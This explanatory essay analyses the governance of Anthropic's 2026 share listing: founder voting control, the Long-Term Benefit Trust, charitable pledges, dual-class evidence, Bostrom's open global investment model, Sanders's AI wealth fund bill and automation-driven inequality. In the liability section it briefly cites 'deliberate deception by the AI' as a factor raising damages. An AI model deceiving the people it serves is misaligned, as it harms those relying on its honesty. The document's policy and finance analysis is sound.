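On paper, the trust can overrule the founders if they act alone. It can replace the four directors it elects, and the new directors could then dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive. The founders' 50.1% doesn't count in those elections.

This assumes that the trust has filled its seats. In early October one of its four seats was empty, and the charter at the time let the chief executive break a tied board vote. The founders' share now lets them choose who fills the other three seats. If the new charter kept the tie-break rule, a single vacancy among the trust's seats would give the founders control of the board.

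Employees could also decide the outcome. Mowshowitz concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The earlier charter had no such provision and required the trust's consent to convert its special share into an ordinary one. On Mowshowitz's reading, the trust wins only if enough employees support it or stay neutral. Employees have Class E shares for votes of this kind and lose them if they join a competitor.

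Employees may have even more influence outside formal votes. If Anthropic's trust dismissed founders whom the staff admired, it might have to take them back, as OpenAI did with Sam Altman in 2023. The founders also helped choose the first trustees, which makes the trust more likely to share their aims and so less likely to clash with them or correct them. Frazier calls the reliance on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

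### The pledges to give away 80%

Each founder has pledged to give 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. At the offer price, each founder's Class A shares are worth about $20 billion, so each would keep about $4 billion.

At most companies, founders who gave away that much stock would also lose most of their votes. Lichtenberg calculates that Anthropic's founders could each give away up to 98% of their shares and keep their say over the Class F share. If all seven did so, they would own about 0.2% of the company and still control 50.1% of the general vote. Rijo also found two irrevocable agreements that let Dario Amodei, the chief executive, vote shares belonging to charitable holders.

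A court probably wouldn't enforce the pledges. American courts sometimes enforce a promise to a particular charity, especially one that has spent money relying on it, but a general promise to give to good causes gives nobody an obvious right to sue. Publishing the pledges in a prospectus adds a little pressure, because investors can sue over statements that were false when the company made them. That wouldn't help much if a founder sincerely intended to give and later changed their mind. Unless the founders have signed binding agreements with particular charities, the pledges depend mainly on their reputations and on pressure from one another. A founder could remove the doubt by transferring the shares to a foundation now, without losing control.

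The pledges weaken one motive for putting profit first, since a founder keeps only 20 cents of each extra dollar. But a founder who cares about what the other 80 cents will fund may want profits just as much as before. Such a founder may also be more willing to take risks. Suppose a strategy has an even chance of multiplying Anthropic's value by 2.2 or reducing it to nothing. A founder who wanted to give away as much as possible would accept, because the expected donation rises by 10%, while one who wanted only a comfortable life would refuse.

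### SpaceX and Meta

Before SpaceX listed in 2026, Elon Musk held roughly 42% of its equity and 79% of its votes. Reuters contrasts the listing, which concentrated power in Musk, with Anthropic's arrangement among seven people. Extra votes like Musk's usually disappear when the owner sells the shares, so he could eventually lose control by selling or giving away much of his stake. But other shareholders would have little chance of taking control from him.

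Mark Zuckerberg owned about 13% of Meta's shares in 2025 but had about 61% of the votes, because his shares carry ten votes each. His control has no time limit, but it would end if he sold enough shares to fall to around 9% of the company. In 2016 the company, then called Facebook, planned to issue non-voting shares so that he could give away most of his fortune and stay in charge. Shareholders sued, and he dropped the plan in 2017. Anthropic's founders secured the freedom to give away most of their wealth and stay in charge before the company had any public shareholders.

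### The case against lasting control

Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argue in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017) that founder control may be good for a young company but tends to become worse with time. The founder's special skill matters less as the business and its technology change. Founders also tend to sell shares, so they bear less of the cost of their own mistakes. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that extra voting rights expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless the other shareholders vote to extend them.

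They develop the point about small stakes in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019). Suppose the controllers own a fraction α of a company, and a decision would bring them a private benefit b while costing all shareholders a total of L. The controllers bear only α × L of that cost, so they go ahead if

L < b / α

The table applies this to Anthropic's founders, with an invented private benefit of $1 billion.

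| | Founders' combined stake | Largest loss to shareholders that they would accept |
|---|---|---|
| At the offering | 9.3% | $11 billion |
| After giving away 80% | 1.9% | $54 billion |
| After giving away 98% | 0.2% | $540 billion |

The same arithmetic explains why controllers rarely give up control voluntarily. If a better management would add $100 billion to Anthropic's value, founders with a 1.9% stake would gain only $1.9 billion by stepping aside. (A founder who cares about charitable giving would count the donated shares too, which makes the problem smaller, but only if the charities keep them.)

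Anthropic's founder share has no fixed end date. It could last for decades if three founders stay, and two of them could then direct it. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument, the pledges make this worse because they reduce the founders' financial stake but not their power.

But the formula applies to any private benefit, whether it is a private jet or the founders' belief that a delay would prevent a disaster. A low financial stake lets founders spend shareholders' money on safety as well as waste it. Suppose a delay costs shareholders $30 billion and spares the public an expected $200 billion of harm. Shareholders with ordinary votes might reject the delay, while founders who valued it at $1 billion would accept it once they had given away 80% of their shares. Bebchuk and Kastiel are mainly concerned with losses to investors. Whether everyone else gains depends on how good the founders' judgement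 is, which the voting structure does not guarantee.

### Protection from short-term pressure

Founders commonly defend extra votes by saying that outside shareholders care too much about the next few quarters. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that one purpose of Anthropic's plan was to protect its founders from outside shareholder pressure. The argument is stronger for an AI developer than for most companies, because the downside of a safety delay is immediate and visible, while investors will never see the harm that a successful delay prevents.

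But shareholders sometimes push for more safety. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about children's safety on its services. Activist shareholders had tried for years to raise the issue at annual meetings, but Zuckerberg's control allowed Meta to resist them.

Special shares also don't protect a company from competitors. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that its business will lose to rivals unless it builds AI that builds better AI, and that the company won't slow frontier AI development on its own. A founder who can ignore shareholders may still feel compelled to release a model because another developer is about to release a similar one. The founders' votes probably help most with delays of weeks or months that the company can withstand, and much less with a long pause that could make it lose the lead.

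### How companies with unequal votes have performed

Shares with unequal votes have become common. According to figures that Lichtenberg cites from the finance professor Jay Ritter, 41% of American companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Among technology companies, 15 out of 31 did.

Ritter also found that since 1980, technology companies with several classes of shares have beaten comparable companies by about 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while technology companies with one class have trailed by 2.4 points. Unequal votes may not be the cause, because founders of the most promising companies can demand better terms, so the group includes some of the most successful listings in history. The high returns also mean that the first public buyers paid less than the shares proved to be worth, perhaps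 partly because they disliked having less voting power.

Studies covering longer periods are less favourable to dual-class shares. *Extreme Governance* (2010), by Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick, found that the value of American dual-class companies tended to rise with insiders' share of the profits and fall with their share of the votes. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, found that dual-class companies were worth more than similar single-class companies when they listed, but that this advantage had disappeared about six to nine years later. In a 2018 speech, Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, presented a comparison of dual-class companies at least seven years after listing. Those whose founders' extra votes never expired traded at a substantial discount to those whose founders'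 extra votes had an expiry date.

These results support Bebchuk and Kastiel on timing, and they fit Ritter's figures, which stop after three years. They are much weaker evidence about AI developers. Share prices don't include most of the harm a company does to other people, so they aren't a test of whether founder control makes AI safer. Six to nine years is also a long time in AI. Someone who expects transformative AI by 2032 may care very little whether Anthropic's founders are still the right people to run it in 2035.

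### Whether buyers paid less

When a company has both voting and non-voting shares on the market, the difference in their prices gives an estimate of what votes are worth. In American companies, a 1983 study by Ronald Lease, John McConnell and Wayne Mikkelson found that shares with better voting rights sold for about 5% more on average, and a 1995 study by Luigi Zingales found about 10%. Votes are valuable mainly because rivals for control might one day compete to buy them. A buyer who gets control pays a further control premium for the power to run the company.

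Investors seem to have placed almost no value on the votes attached to Anthropic's Class A shares. Google, Nvidia and the other private buyers paid $83 for each nonvoting Class N share, the same price the public paid for a Class A share. This makes sense, because Class A votes can decide an election only if the founders leave or can't agree. The comparison is imperfect because Class N shares generally gain a vote when their owner sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, and some of the private buyers also wanted to support a large customer.

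Nobody could buy an Anthropic share with effective votes, so the equal prices don't show whether both classes would have sold for more if the founders had kept no special share. Demand was strong. The offer price was above the planned range, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026), and the shares closed higher, at $88.91, on their second day. Some buyers may even have paid more because the founders would stay in charge.

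Even a large discount would have cost the founders little. Suppose the shares' weak voting rights led buyers to pay 10% less than the roughly $92 a share they would otherwise have paid. Without the discount, Anthropic could have raised the same $91.6 billion by issuing 993 million shares instead of 1,103 million. The extra 110 million shares are 0.6% of the company, worth about $9 billion at the offer price. The founders, who together own 9%, would have borne less than $1 billion of that cost. Employees and earlier investors would have borne the rest, while the founders received all the extra votes.

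## Selling widely to win political protection

A special share protects Anthropic's founders from other shareholders, but it wouldn't stop a government from seizing the company or taxing away its profits. An owner who fears this may therefore want many other people to own shares, which would give them a reason to defend the company.

Suppose a founder owns all of a company and faces a 40% chance that the government will take it without payment. On average the founder keeps 60% of its value. If spreading 30% of the shares among other people cuts the chance to 10%, the founder keeps

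70% × 90% = 63%

The founder gains even by giving the shares away, but gains far more by selling them. Buyers who also see a 10% risk would pay 27% of the company's value for the shares, bringing the founder's total to 90% of that value.

If x is the fraction given away, p the chance of expropriation before the gift and q the chance after it, a gift pays if

(1 − x) × (1 − q) > 1 − p

| Fraction given away | Chance of expropriation must fall from 40% to below |
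|---|---|
| 5% | 37% |
| 10% | 33% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 40% | 0% |

An owner who cares only about money should never give away a larger fraction than the chance of losing everything. The case for giving is much weaker if the government would take only part of the company. With a 40% chance of losing half, the owner already keeps 80% on average, so giving away 30% would leave the owner with less, 70%, even if it removed the risk completely.

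### When wide ownership protects a company

A fall from 40% to 10% is a lot to expect from a change in who owns the shares. Suppose Anthropic's owners spread 30% of the company, worth $450 billion at the offer price, equally among 100 million Americans. Each would have $4,500 of shares. If the government then seized the whole company and divided it equally among about 340 million Americans, each would get about $4,400. The new shareholders would lose almost nothing, and Americans who had no shares would gain. If the owners had instead divided the 30% equally among all Americans, each would have about $1,300 of shares and could get $4,400 by voting to seize the company.

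So small shareholders who care only about money won't protect a founder, unless they expect the government to run the company badly. Spreading shares works better if the new owners have unusual influence, or if the public sees the founder's remaining stake as fair. Nick Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, compares the strategy to how multinational companies sometimes invite prominent local business families to co-invest in expensive projects where the rule of law is weak. Even a few such families can protect a project because they are powerful.

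For this protection to work, the government must also be unable to take the founder's shares while leaving everyone else's alone. A tax on holdings above $1 billion would do that, and small shareholders might welcome it. The new owners also have to keep their shares. If most sell quickly, as Russians did with their vouchers in the 1990s, the founder loses the allies that selling widely was meant to win.

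When a founder who owns only part of a company gives away their own shares, the other owners are protected too but bear none of the cost. If the company issues new shares for the gift instead, all the owners share the cost. Rival developers would still benefit without contributing if the gift made the public friendlier to the whole industry.

Lower political risk also raises the price of shares that the founder sells later. If a share will be worth $1,000 in ten years unless the government takes it, buyers who require a 10% annual return would pay $231 when the chance of expropriation is 40%, and $347 when it is 10%.

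### Bostrom's open global investment model

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks AI developers may be more exposed to expropriation than defence contractors are. Defence contractors protect themselves by lobbying, hiring former officials and placing factories in politically important districts. AI developers could make enormous profits while employing few people, and the public may blame them for job losses.

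In his open global investment model, one or more ordinary companies develop AI under government regulation and sell shares as widely as possible. Buyers could include individuals anywhere, pension funds, charities, foreign governments and sovereign wealth funds (investment funds that governments own). Even citizens and governments of rival countries could invest, perhaps capped at 20% for any one country.

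Voting rights could differ between classes of shares. Bostrom gives an example with one vote for each Class A share, 10 for Class B and 1,000 for Class C. Anyone could buy Class A, while Classes B and C would be open only to citizens of countries that accepted a framework for responsible AI. He would like both votes and profits to be widely spread, but his illustrative numbers could easily concentrate the votes. If 89% of the shares were Class A, 10% Class B and 1% Class C, Class C would carry 84% of the votes.

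The host government, probably that of the United States, would promise not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. It would keep the power to ban dangerous products or halt development. Ideally it would put its promises into laws and treaties, since a later government can easily ignore an informal pledge. The company could make seizure harder by keeping data centres and intellectual property abroad.

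Bostrom suggests giving foreign governments a way to switch off American data centres. For example, nine countries could each hold a cryptographic key, and the data centres would run only while at least four of them kept sending signed messages. Stopping the machines would then take at least six countries acting together. The switch would let them punish a broken promise, though a government worried about national security might see the switch itself as a reason to seize the company.

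He gives three reasons for the model. It relies on property law that courts and investors already understand, instead of an institution invented for AI. It gives powerful people at home and abroad a stake in protecting the company, and gives rival countries a share of the profits as an alternative to racing or sabotage. It could also start soon, because it requires less of today's AI companies and governments than a nationalised or United Nations project would.

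Anthropic's listing was a small step towards this model. Small investors could buy at most about 1% of the company in the offering, and the founders' special share weakens the promise of influence to people who might otherwise support a rival project.

### Is it more equal than a national project?

Bostrom argues that open investment would spread ownership more equally than an American government project would. He uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's people, owned an AI project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient for the world would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He puts the figure for world share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

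The arithmetic for the American project is right, but the other figure is an estimate. Bostrom starts from a coefficient of 0.889 for all wealth and raises it slightly because financial assets are more concentrated than wealth overall. In the United States, for example, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares and about 35% of total wealth.

The result is sensitive to how many people own no shares at all. If that fraction is z, and the coefficient among people who do own shares is G, the coefficient for everyone is

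1 − (1 − z) × (1 − G)

| People who own no shares | Gini among shareholders | Gini for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.96 |

These inputs are invented, but the last two rows show that plausible changes to them can remove the whole difference. Concentrated ownership of the AI company can also remove it. If the coefficient for the public's shares were 0.91, but a few founders and early investors kept half the company, the overall coefficient would be about 0.96.

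The comparison also treats owning a share as if it were a gain. Someone who pays $1,000 for a share worth $1,000 is no richer until its price rises, and the founder who sold it has the $1,000. Citizens would receive their stakes in the American project without buying them, though they would pay for the project through taxes.

Other considerations favour Bostrom's open investment model. A national project might not give Americans equal stakes, or any real control. Harry Truman was vice president but learned of the atomic bomb project only after Roosevelt's death. Many governments would tax dividends and capital gains from a company with shareholders around the world, and could spend the money on people who owned no shares. The Gini figures are too close and too uncertain to show which model is more equal, but open investment would clearly reach more countries.

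### Objections to rewarding the early owners

Some critics object that the model would protect a huge windfall for founders and early investors even if building very powerful AI has increased the risk of human extinction. One critic had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic at a valuation of $1 billion because he didn't want to contribute to that risk. Anthropic's valuation has since risen 1,500-fold, making fortunes for investors who didn't share his scruples.

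Bostrom replied that the economy generally doesn't pay people according to how they affect extinction risk, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating wealth from people who followed the existing rules. He said critics can express disapproval through moral blame. He also said that open investment is compatible with progressive taxation, such as an extra 10% tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, or above 1% of GDP.

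At those thresholds, the tax wouldn't reach Anthropic's founders, whose shares are worth about $20 billion each. A lower threshold would answer the critics better but worry investors more. Bostrom accepts that tax rates approaching 100% would amount to confiscation, which leaves open how high a lawful tax could go before it broke the government's promise to investors. To earn their trust, a government would have to settle that limit before they bought shares.

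Developers could also pay for the danger they create through liability. Robin Hanson has proposed damages of

D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm to victims, M and F are numbers set by law, and N counts how many of eight warning signs, such as deliberate deception by the AI, contributed to the harm. If H were $10 billion, M $1 billion, F 2 and N 4, the developer would owe $176 billion. This would punish recklessness without confiscating the profits of careful developers, but it depends on a harmful accident that leaves both a court to hear the case and a company able to pay.

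### People who can't afford shares

Poor people would get little from a right to buy shares. If someone who earns $1,000 a year invests 1% of that and the investment grows a hundredfold, they end up with $1,000, while someone who earns $1 million and does the same ends up with $1 million. Bostrom acknowledges this but replies that poor people outside America would probably have even less influence over an American government project or a private company. Their governments, charities or religious organisations could also buy shares for them.

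Those buyers would also need money, and poor countries have many other uses for it. Giving shares away would help more than allowing people to buy them. This is the idea behind universal basic capital, a grant of assets to every person.

### Shareholders who oppose safety rules

Wide ownership could also lead millions of people to oppose regulation. If 100 million Americans each had $4,500 of Anthropic shares, a safety rule that cut the share price by 20% would cost each of them $900.

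Bostrom answers that the government could still regulate the company, so a dangerous project would need approval from both, whereas a government project would need only the government's. A public benefit corporation could also put safety ahead of profit, and shareholders would have to live in the world their company created. But he accepts that competition would limit what one careful company could achieve, because a competitor might sell a product that the careful company refused to release.

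The two approvals protect the public only if they are independent. The model encourages the people with the most influence over the government to buy shares, so that they will oppose seizure. As shareholders, they might also oppose an expensive safety rule.

### Sanders's plan for a public half

American politicians were discussing large public stakes in AI companies by mid-2026. In one survey, 69% of Americans supported forcing AI companies to hand half their stock to a public wealth fund (Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). This suggests that owners have a reason to worry about expropriation, though the chance of it could be far lower than 69%, since passing a law is harder than answering a survey.

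Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to do this, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, on 18 June 2026. A company would pay the tax in newly issued shares until the U.S. Treasury held 50% of its stock. A company with 100 shares would have to issue 100 more, according to *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique from the American Action Forum, a conservative-leaning think tank. This would halve each existing owner's percentage. Anthropic's founders, for example, would go from owning about 9% to less than 5%.

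The government would receive a proportional number of shares in each existing class. Read literally, this would give it as many special shares as Anthropic's founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust hold. The founders and the trust would both lose their majorities, though the government wouldn't have one either.

The bill would also make it more expensive to raise money. Whenever a company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund the same number again. If new investors bought a fraction d of the enlarged company, the existing private owners would come out ahead only if

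(1 − 2d) × V₁ > V₀

instead of (1 − d) × V₁ > V₀. On the terms of Anthropic's funding round in May 2026, the money would have had to make the company 15.6% more valuable, instead of 7.2%. Owners would have a strong reason to borrow instead.

The tax would cover companies with over $200 million a year in revenue from AI services, AI data centres, computing hardware for AI or advanced robotics. A company that crossed that threshold would go from owing nothing to owing half its shares, so its value would have to double for its owners to be as well off as before. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them from their AI businesses, which would break up Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

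The president would nominate a seven-member commission from lists supplied by Congress, and the commission would vote the fund's shares and choose directors. The commissioners and directors would have to promote workers' welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency. The directors could do so even at shareholders' expense, and nobody could sue them for it.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5% of the fund each year would provide over $1,000 for every American. That is correct if the fund is worth $7 trillion, since 5% would be $350 billion.

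Finding the cash would be harder. Half of Anthropic is worth $750 billion at the offer price, and 5% of that is $37.5 billion. Anthropic would have to pay private owners the same dividend, for a total of $75 billion, more than its revenue at the September 2026 rate. Chip makers could pay more, but the bill also bars payouts that would require the fund to sell shares. Large payments would probably have to wait until AI developers earned far more than they do now.

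Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. The bill may still have influenced AI companies, because owners deciding whether to offer a small stake have to consider what a future Congress might take.

### OpenAI's offer of 5%

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people who own no shares. The proposal appears in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a policy paper on how governments should prepare for AI more capable than people. OpenAI describes the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory".

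President Trump took up the idea of public stakes in June, telling reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). He named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as possible partners, but Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described Anthropic as not taking part in the plan.

In July the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). Altman wanted every leading American developer to give the same percentage, which would stop rivals from benefiting from OpenAI's gift without giving up a stake themselves. The talks had gone on for more than a year but were still "conceptual", and the plan might need an act of Congress, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly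 offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still discussed an AI wealth fund as an idea in circulation.

Giving away 5% to avoid losing 50% is worthwhile only if the danger is serious and the gift reduces it enough. Suppose OpenAI's owners see a 20% chance that Sanders's plan will become law, so they expect to keep 90% of the company on average. If they gave away 5%, the chance would have to fall below 10.5% for them to come out ahead. If the chance started at 10%, the gift would leave them no better off even if it removed the danger completely.

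A gift this small probably would not change many voters' minds, though it seems more likely to win over officials. At the November valuations, 5% of both OpenAI and Anthropic would be worth about $138 billion, or $400 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% a year, each person would get $20 a year. The Alaska Permanent Fund, the state oil fund that Altman took as his model, paid each resident $1,000 in 2025.

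If OpenAI issued new shares for the gift, the OpenAI Foundation would bear about a fifth of the cost because its stake would be diluted. At the $852 billion valuation, this would shift about $9 billion from a charity that exists to benefit all of humanity to a fund for Americans.

### Sale, gift or forced transfer

A sale at a fair price leaves the founder's incentives largely intact, because the buyers pay for what they get. A gift reduces the reward for starting a company only if future founders expect to make one too. That expectation could form quickly. Morin (2026), a commentator on business risk, warns that once one developer gives, it becomes harder for the others to refuse.

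A forced transfer does the most damage to incentives when investors expect it. Suppose a new AI company costs $10 billion to build and has a one in ten chance of being worth $150 billion. Its expected value is $15 billion, so investors would fund it. If they expect the government to take half of the company if it succeeds, the expected value of their investment falls to $7.5 billion, which is less than the cost, and they wouldn't fund it. A transfer that surprised everyone and never happened again would leave this calculation unchanged, but Sanders's bill would apply to future companies as soon as they reached the revenue threshold.

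Once the government owned half of a company, its stake would do much less to discourage projects the company paid for from its own profits. The government would bear half the cost of such a project and receive half the gain, so any project worthwhile before would still be worthwhile for private owners. The damage would fall mainly on new companies and companies that had to sell shares, a group that includes most AI developers. Sanders might not count all of this as damage, since he wants the public to be able to slow AI down.

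A gift creates a different problem because the giver usually wants something in return. Morin contrasts a dividend, which people receive on property they already own, with a retainer, a fee paid to keep someone friendly. Alaskans receive oil money because their state owns the oil. OpenAI would be giving shares to the government that regulates it, reportedly to "address political blowback". If the government took the shares as a tax, it would owe the company nothing, so Morin thinks a tax is less likely to buy favours.

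### Would a government shareholder regulate more gently?

When OpenAI's offer became public, the government was already involved in both the release and the use of advanced AI. OpenAI had restricted the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request in June 2026, and soon afterwards a presidential directive told security agencies to adopt advanced AI faster. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) pointed out that a stake would give the government a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit releases.

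The new financial interest would be smaller than it seems, because the government already taxes corporate profits at 21%. If a delay cost a profitable developer $10 billion before tax, the government would eventually lose $2.1 billion in revenue. It would lose about $2.5 billion if it also held a 5% stake, and about $6 billion if it held 50%. If the government considered only money, a 5% stake should hardly change its decisions, but Sanders's 50% stake could.

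A stake in a single company could still distort decisions more than a tax does. If the government delays one developer's model and customers switch to a rival, the rival's taxes replace much of the lost revenue, but the government's shares still lose value. Officials might therefore favour the company the government partly owns. Equal stakes in every developer would remove that bias, but the government would then gain if the developers competed less and charged more. The Sanders bill would forbid the commission from coordinating rivals, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce this when every government director has the same goals.

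Politicians may also care more about a visible payment than about the same amount of tax. If voters received $1,000 a year from the fund, a safety rule that cut AI share prices by 30% would eventually cost each of them $300 a year. The bill instructs the commissioners to put safety ahead of profit, but voters would still complain to Congress about the lost income.

Experience doesn't settle whether government stakes in companies weaken regulation. The US government acquired about 10% of the chip maker Intel in 2025, and a speaker in Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* put the number of announced federal equity deals at about 30. These deals are too recent to show much about regulation. Supporters of public stakes point to Norway, whose oil fund owns shares in most of the world's large companies without making Norway a weak regulator. But the fund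 invests abroad, so Norway has little power to regulate most of those companies.

Morin suggests non-voting shares, an independent manager and a barrier between the fund and the agencies that review models. These would limit political meddling in the companies, but the government would still lose money when the shares fell. Gradually selling the AI shares and buying a broad mix of investments would reduce this conflict of interest. It would also reduce the political protection the developers had hoped to get from their gift, because the government would have less to lose by regulating them harshly or taking the rest.

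## Who would own the gains under different terms of sale

If machines did all the work, nearly all income would go to owners instead of workers. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel argue that the gaps between owners would then keep growing.

### How ownership compounds

Trammell and Patel start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to rise because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker has only two hands, so a third hammer adds little. As the rich accumulated capital, each new machine earned less and the workers who used them earned more, which held inequality back. Robots that need no workers would stay useful however many there were, so the rich could keep accumulating capital without driving down their own returns.

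People would start from very unequal positions. The richest 1% of Americans own 54% of publicly traded shares, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the poorest half own 1%. About half of the poorest half's assets are property, mostly their own homes, and cheap houses can't be used to build or run robots. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

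If some people also earn more than others, inequality keeps rising from there. Suppose private investors hold 20% of all wealth and earn 30% a year, everyone else earns 25%, and nobody spends any of it. The ratio of private investors' wealth to everyone else's starts at 0.25 and grows by a factor of 1.30/1.25, or 1.04, each year. After t years it is

0.25 × 1.04^t

After 20 years the ratio is 0.55, which means that private investors hold about 35% of all wealth. They hold half after 35 years and 90% after 91 years. (Everyone else still does well in absolute terms, with 87 times as much wealth after 20 years as at the start.)

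Differences in saving have the same effect, because wealth grows by the return multiplied by the fraction of it that the owner reinvests.

| What differs | Private investors' wealth grows by | Everyone else's grows by | Private investors' share after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns: 30% against 25% | 30% | 25% | 35% |
| Saving: 90% of income against 70%, with returns of 25% for all | 22.5% | 17.5% | 37% |
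| Both | 27% | 17.5% | 54% |

Private investors' share rises faster when growth is fast. If the returns were 6% and 5% instead of 30% and 25%, the same ratio, private investors would hold only 23% after 20 years.

The example assumes that the gap in returns lasts. Trammell and Patel suggest it might, partly because large investors can afford better advice and buy into young companies that small investors can't. Today, entrepreneurs who start with little also displace some old fortunes. If AI systems founded the new companies, the profits would go to whoever already owned those systems, and people who start with little could no longer build fortunes this way. An heir who spent the family's capital would have no way to earn it back.

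### Who can buy the fastest-growing companies

Private companies' share of American corporate capital has more than doubled since 2000, to 19%. American rules make it hard for these companies to raise money from individuals unless they have at least $1 million besides their home, or an income above $200,000 ($300,000 for a couple). The growth of private companies makes inequality worse only if they also earn more for their owners than listed companies do. *Private Capital Markets and Inequality* (Gocmen, Martínez-Toledano and Mittal, 2026) looked for such a difference among start-ups.

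Gocmen and colleagues analyzed about 456,000 deals made between 2004 and 2022, a period when wealthy individuals' yearly investment in American start-ups rose from $0.4 billion to $15 billion. By the end of 2022 these investments were worth $327 billion, almost twice what the same money would have been worth in any of three major stock market indexes. Start-ups have no daily share price, so they compared each company's valuation in one funding round with that in the previous one, and corrected for successful companies raising money more often.

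A US tax change helped to test whether money from wealthy individuals causes companies to stay private. Investors who held shares in qualifying small companies for five years had been able to exclude half of their gains from tax, up to a limit. The government raised the excluded part to 75% in 2009 and 100% in 2010. Before the change, a qualifying company had a 4.3% chance of raising money from wealthy individuals. The change raised that chance by 2.7 percentage points compared with companies that didn't qualify, and made qualifying companies 5.2 points more likely to stay private and in business. So money from rich investors seems to help companies stay private, which means other people have to wait longer to invest in them.

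To measure the effect on inequality, Gocmen and colleagues recalculated American wealth as if these investors had bought the Nasdaq-100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. The richest 0.5% of Americans' share of the country's wealth rose from about 22% in 2010 to 23% in 2022, and the extra returns on start-ups account for 26% of that increase.

The 26% estimate depends heavily on one adjustment. Tax records showed $152 billion of excluded gains, but the deal data could account for only $28 billion, so Gocmen and colleagues multiplied all the gains by about 5.4. Without this step, the estimate is 5%. A 2025 version of the paper put it at 14%. Even 26% of the increase is only about 0.4% of American wealth, though the data end in 2022, before the largest rises in the value of AI companies.

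The average also doesn't show how few investors did well. The median investor earned close to zero, according to Martínez-Toledano in the Stone Centre's *How high-net-worth investors in private capital markets are reshaping US wealth inequality*. The same people tend to rank near the top year after year, according to the Stone Centre's summary of the research, which suggests that skill or connections matter as well as permission to invest. A small saver who picked one or two start-ups would probably lose money, though a fund that bought hundreds might come close to the average.

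*Private Innovation and Wealth Inequality* (2026) gives private ownership a much larger role. Between 1979 and 2015, private companies' share of the profits from patented inventions rose from 16.5% to 38.9%, while the richest 1% of Americans' share of the country's wealth rose from 23.2% to 35.8%. In the paper's model, the top 1%'s share of wealth would have risen about 4 percentage points instead of nearly 13 if private companies' share of patent profits had stayed at its 1979 level. Many other things also rose steadily over those decades, so the evidence that private ownership contributed to the increase comes mostly from the model.

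Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2026), in *Democratizing Private Markets*, calculate that small investors would barely gain from opening private markets to everyone, even if they faced no extra costs, because the private market is too small to matter much to them. Their money would also make it cheaper for private companies to raise capital, which would shrink the extra return on private shares. The gap between 30% and 25% in the compounding example might therefore close once more people could invest. But the argument about size is based on today's private market, and would be weaker if a few private AI companies came to make up much of the economy.

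### What the 2026 listings changed

By the time Anthropic listed its shares, private holders had already made enormous gains. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91. Together with 1.1 billion other share awards, these were worth close to a quarter of a trillion dollars at the $83 offer price. The venture firm Sound Ventures had turned $435 million into about $7 billion. But *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) counts only a handful of venture firms whose stakes are worth more than ten times what they paid.

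People who buy shares on the public market can't repeat the early investors' gains. Anthropic's value had risen 1,500-fold, to $1.5 trillion, since investors could buy in at $1 billion. Another 1,500-fold rise would take it to $2,250 trillion, more than five times Forethought's estimate of the value of all the world's productive physical capital.

In dollars, however, most of the gains may be still to come. If Anthropic grew from $1.5 trillion to $18 trillion, its shareholders would gain $16.5 trillion, at least 11 times what all its earlier investors and staff have gained so far. Someone who expects transformative AI should therefore think the listing matters a great deal. But the public bought only about 6% of the company, so it would get about $1 trillion of that gain unless earlier holders sold it more shares.

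Investors who bought on the open market when trading began paid $111.50 a share, and within about a week the price had fallen below $83. By early December it had reached $123.20. People who got shares at the offer price did better, but Anthropic had set aside no more than a fifth of the public offering for small investors.

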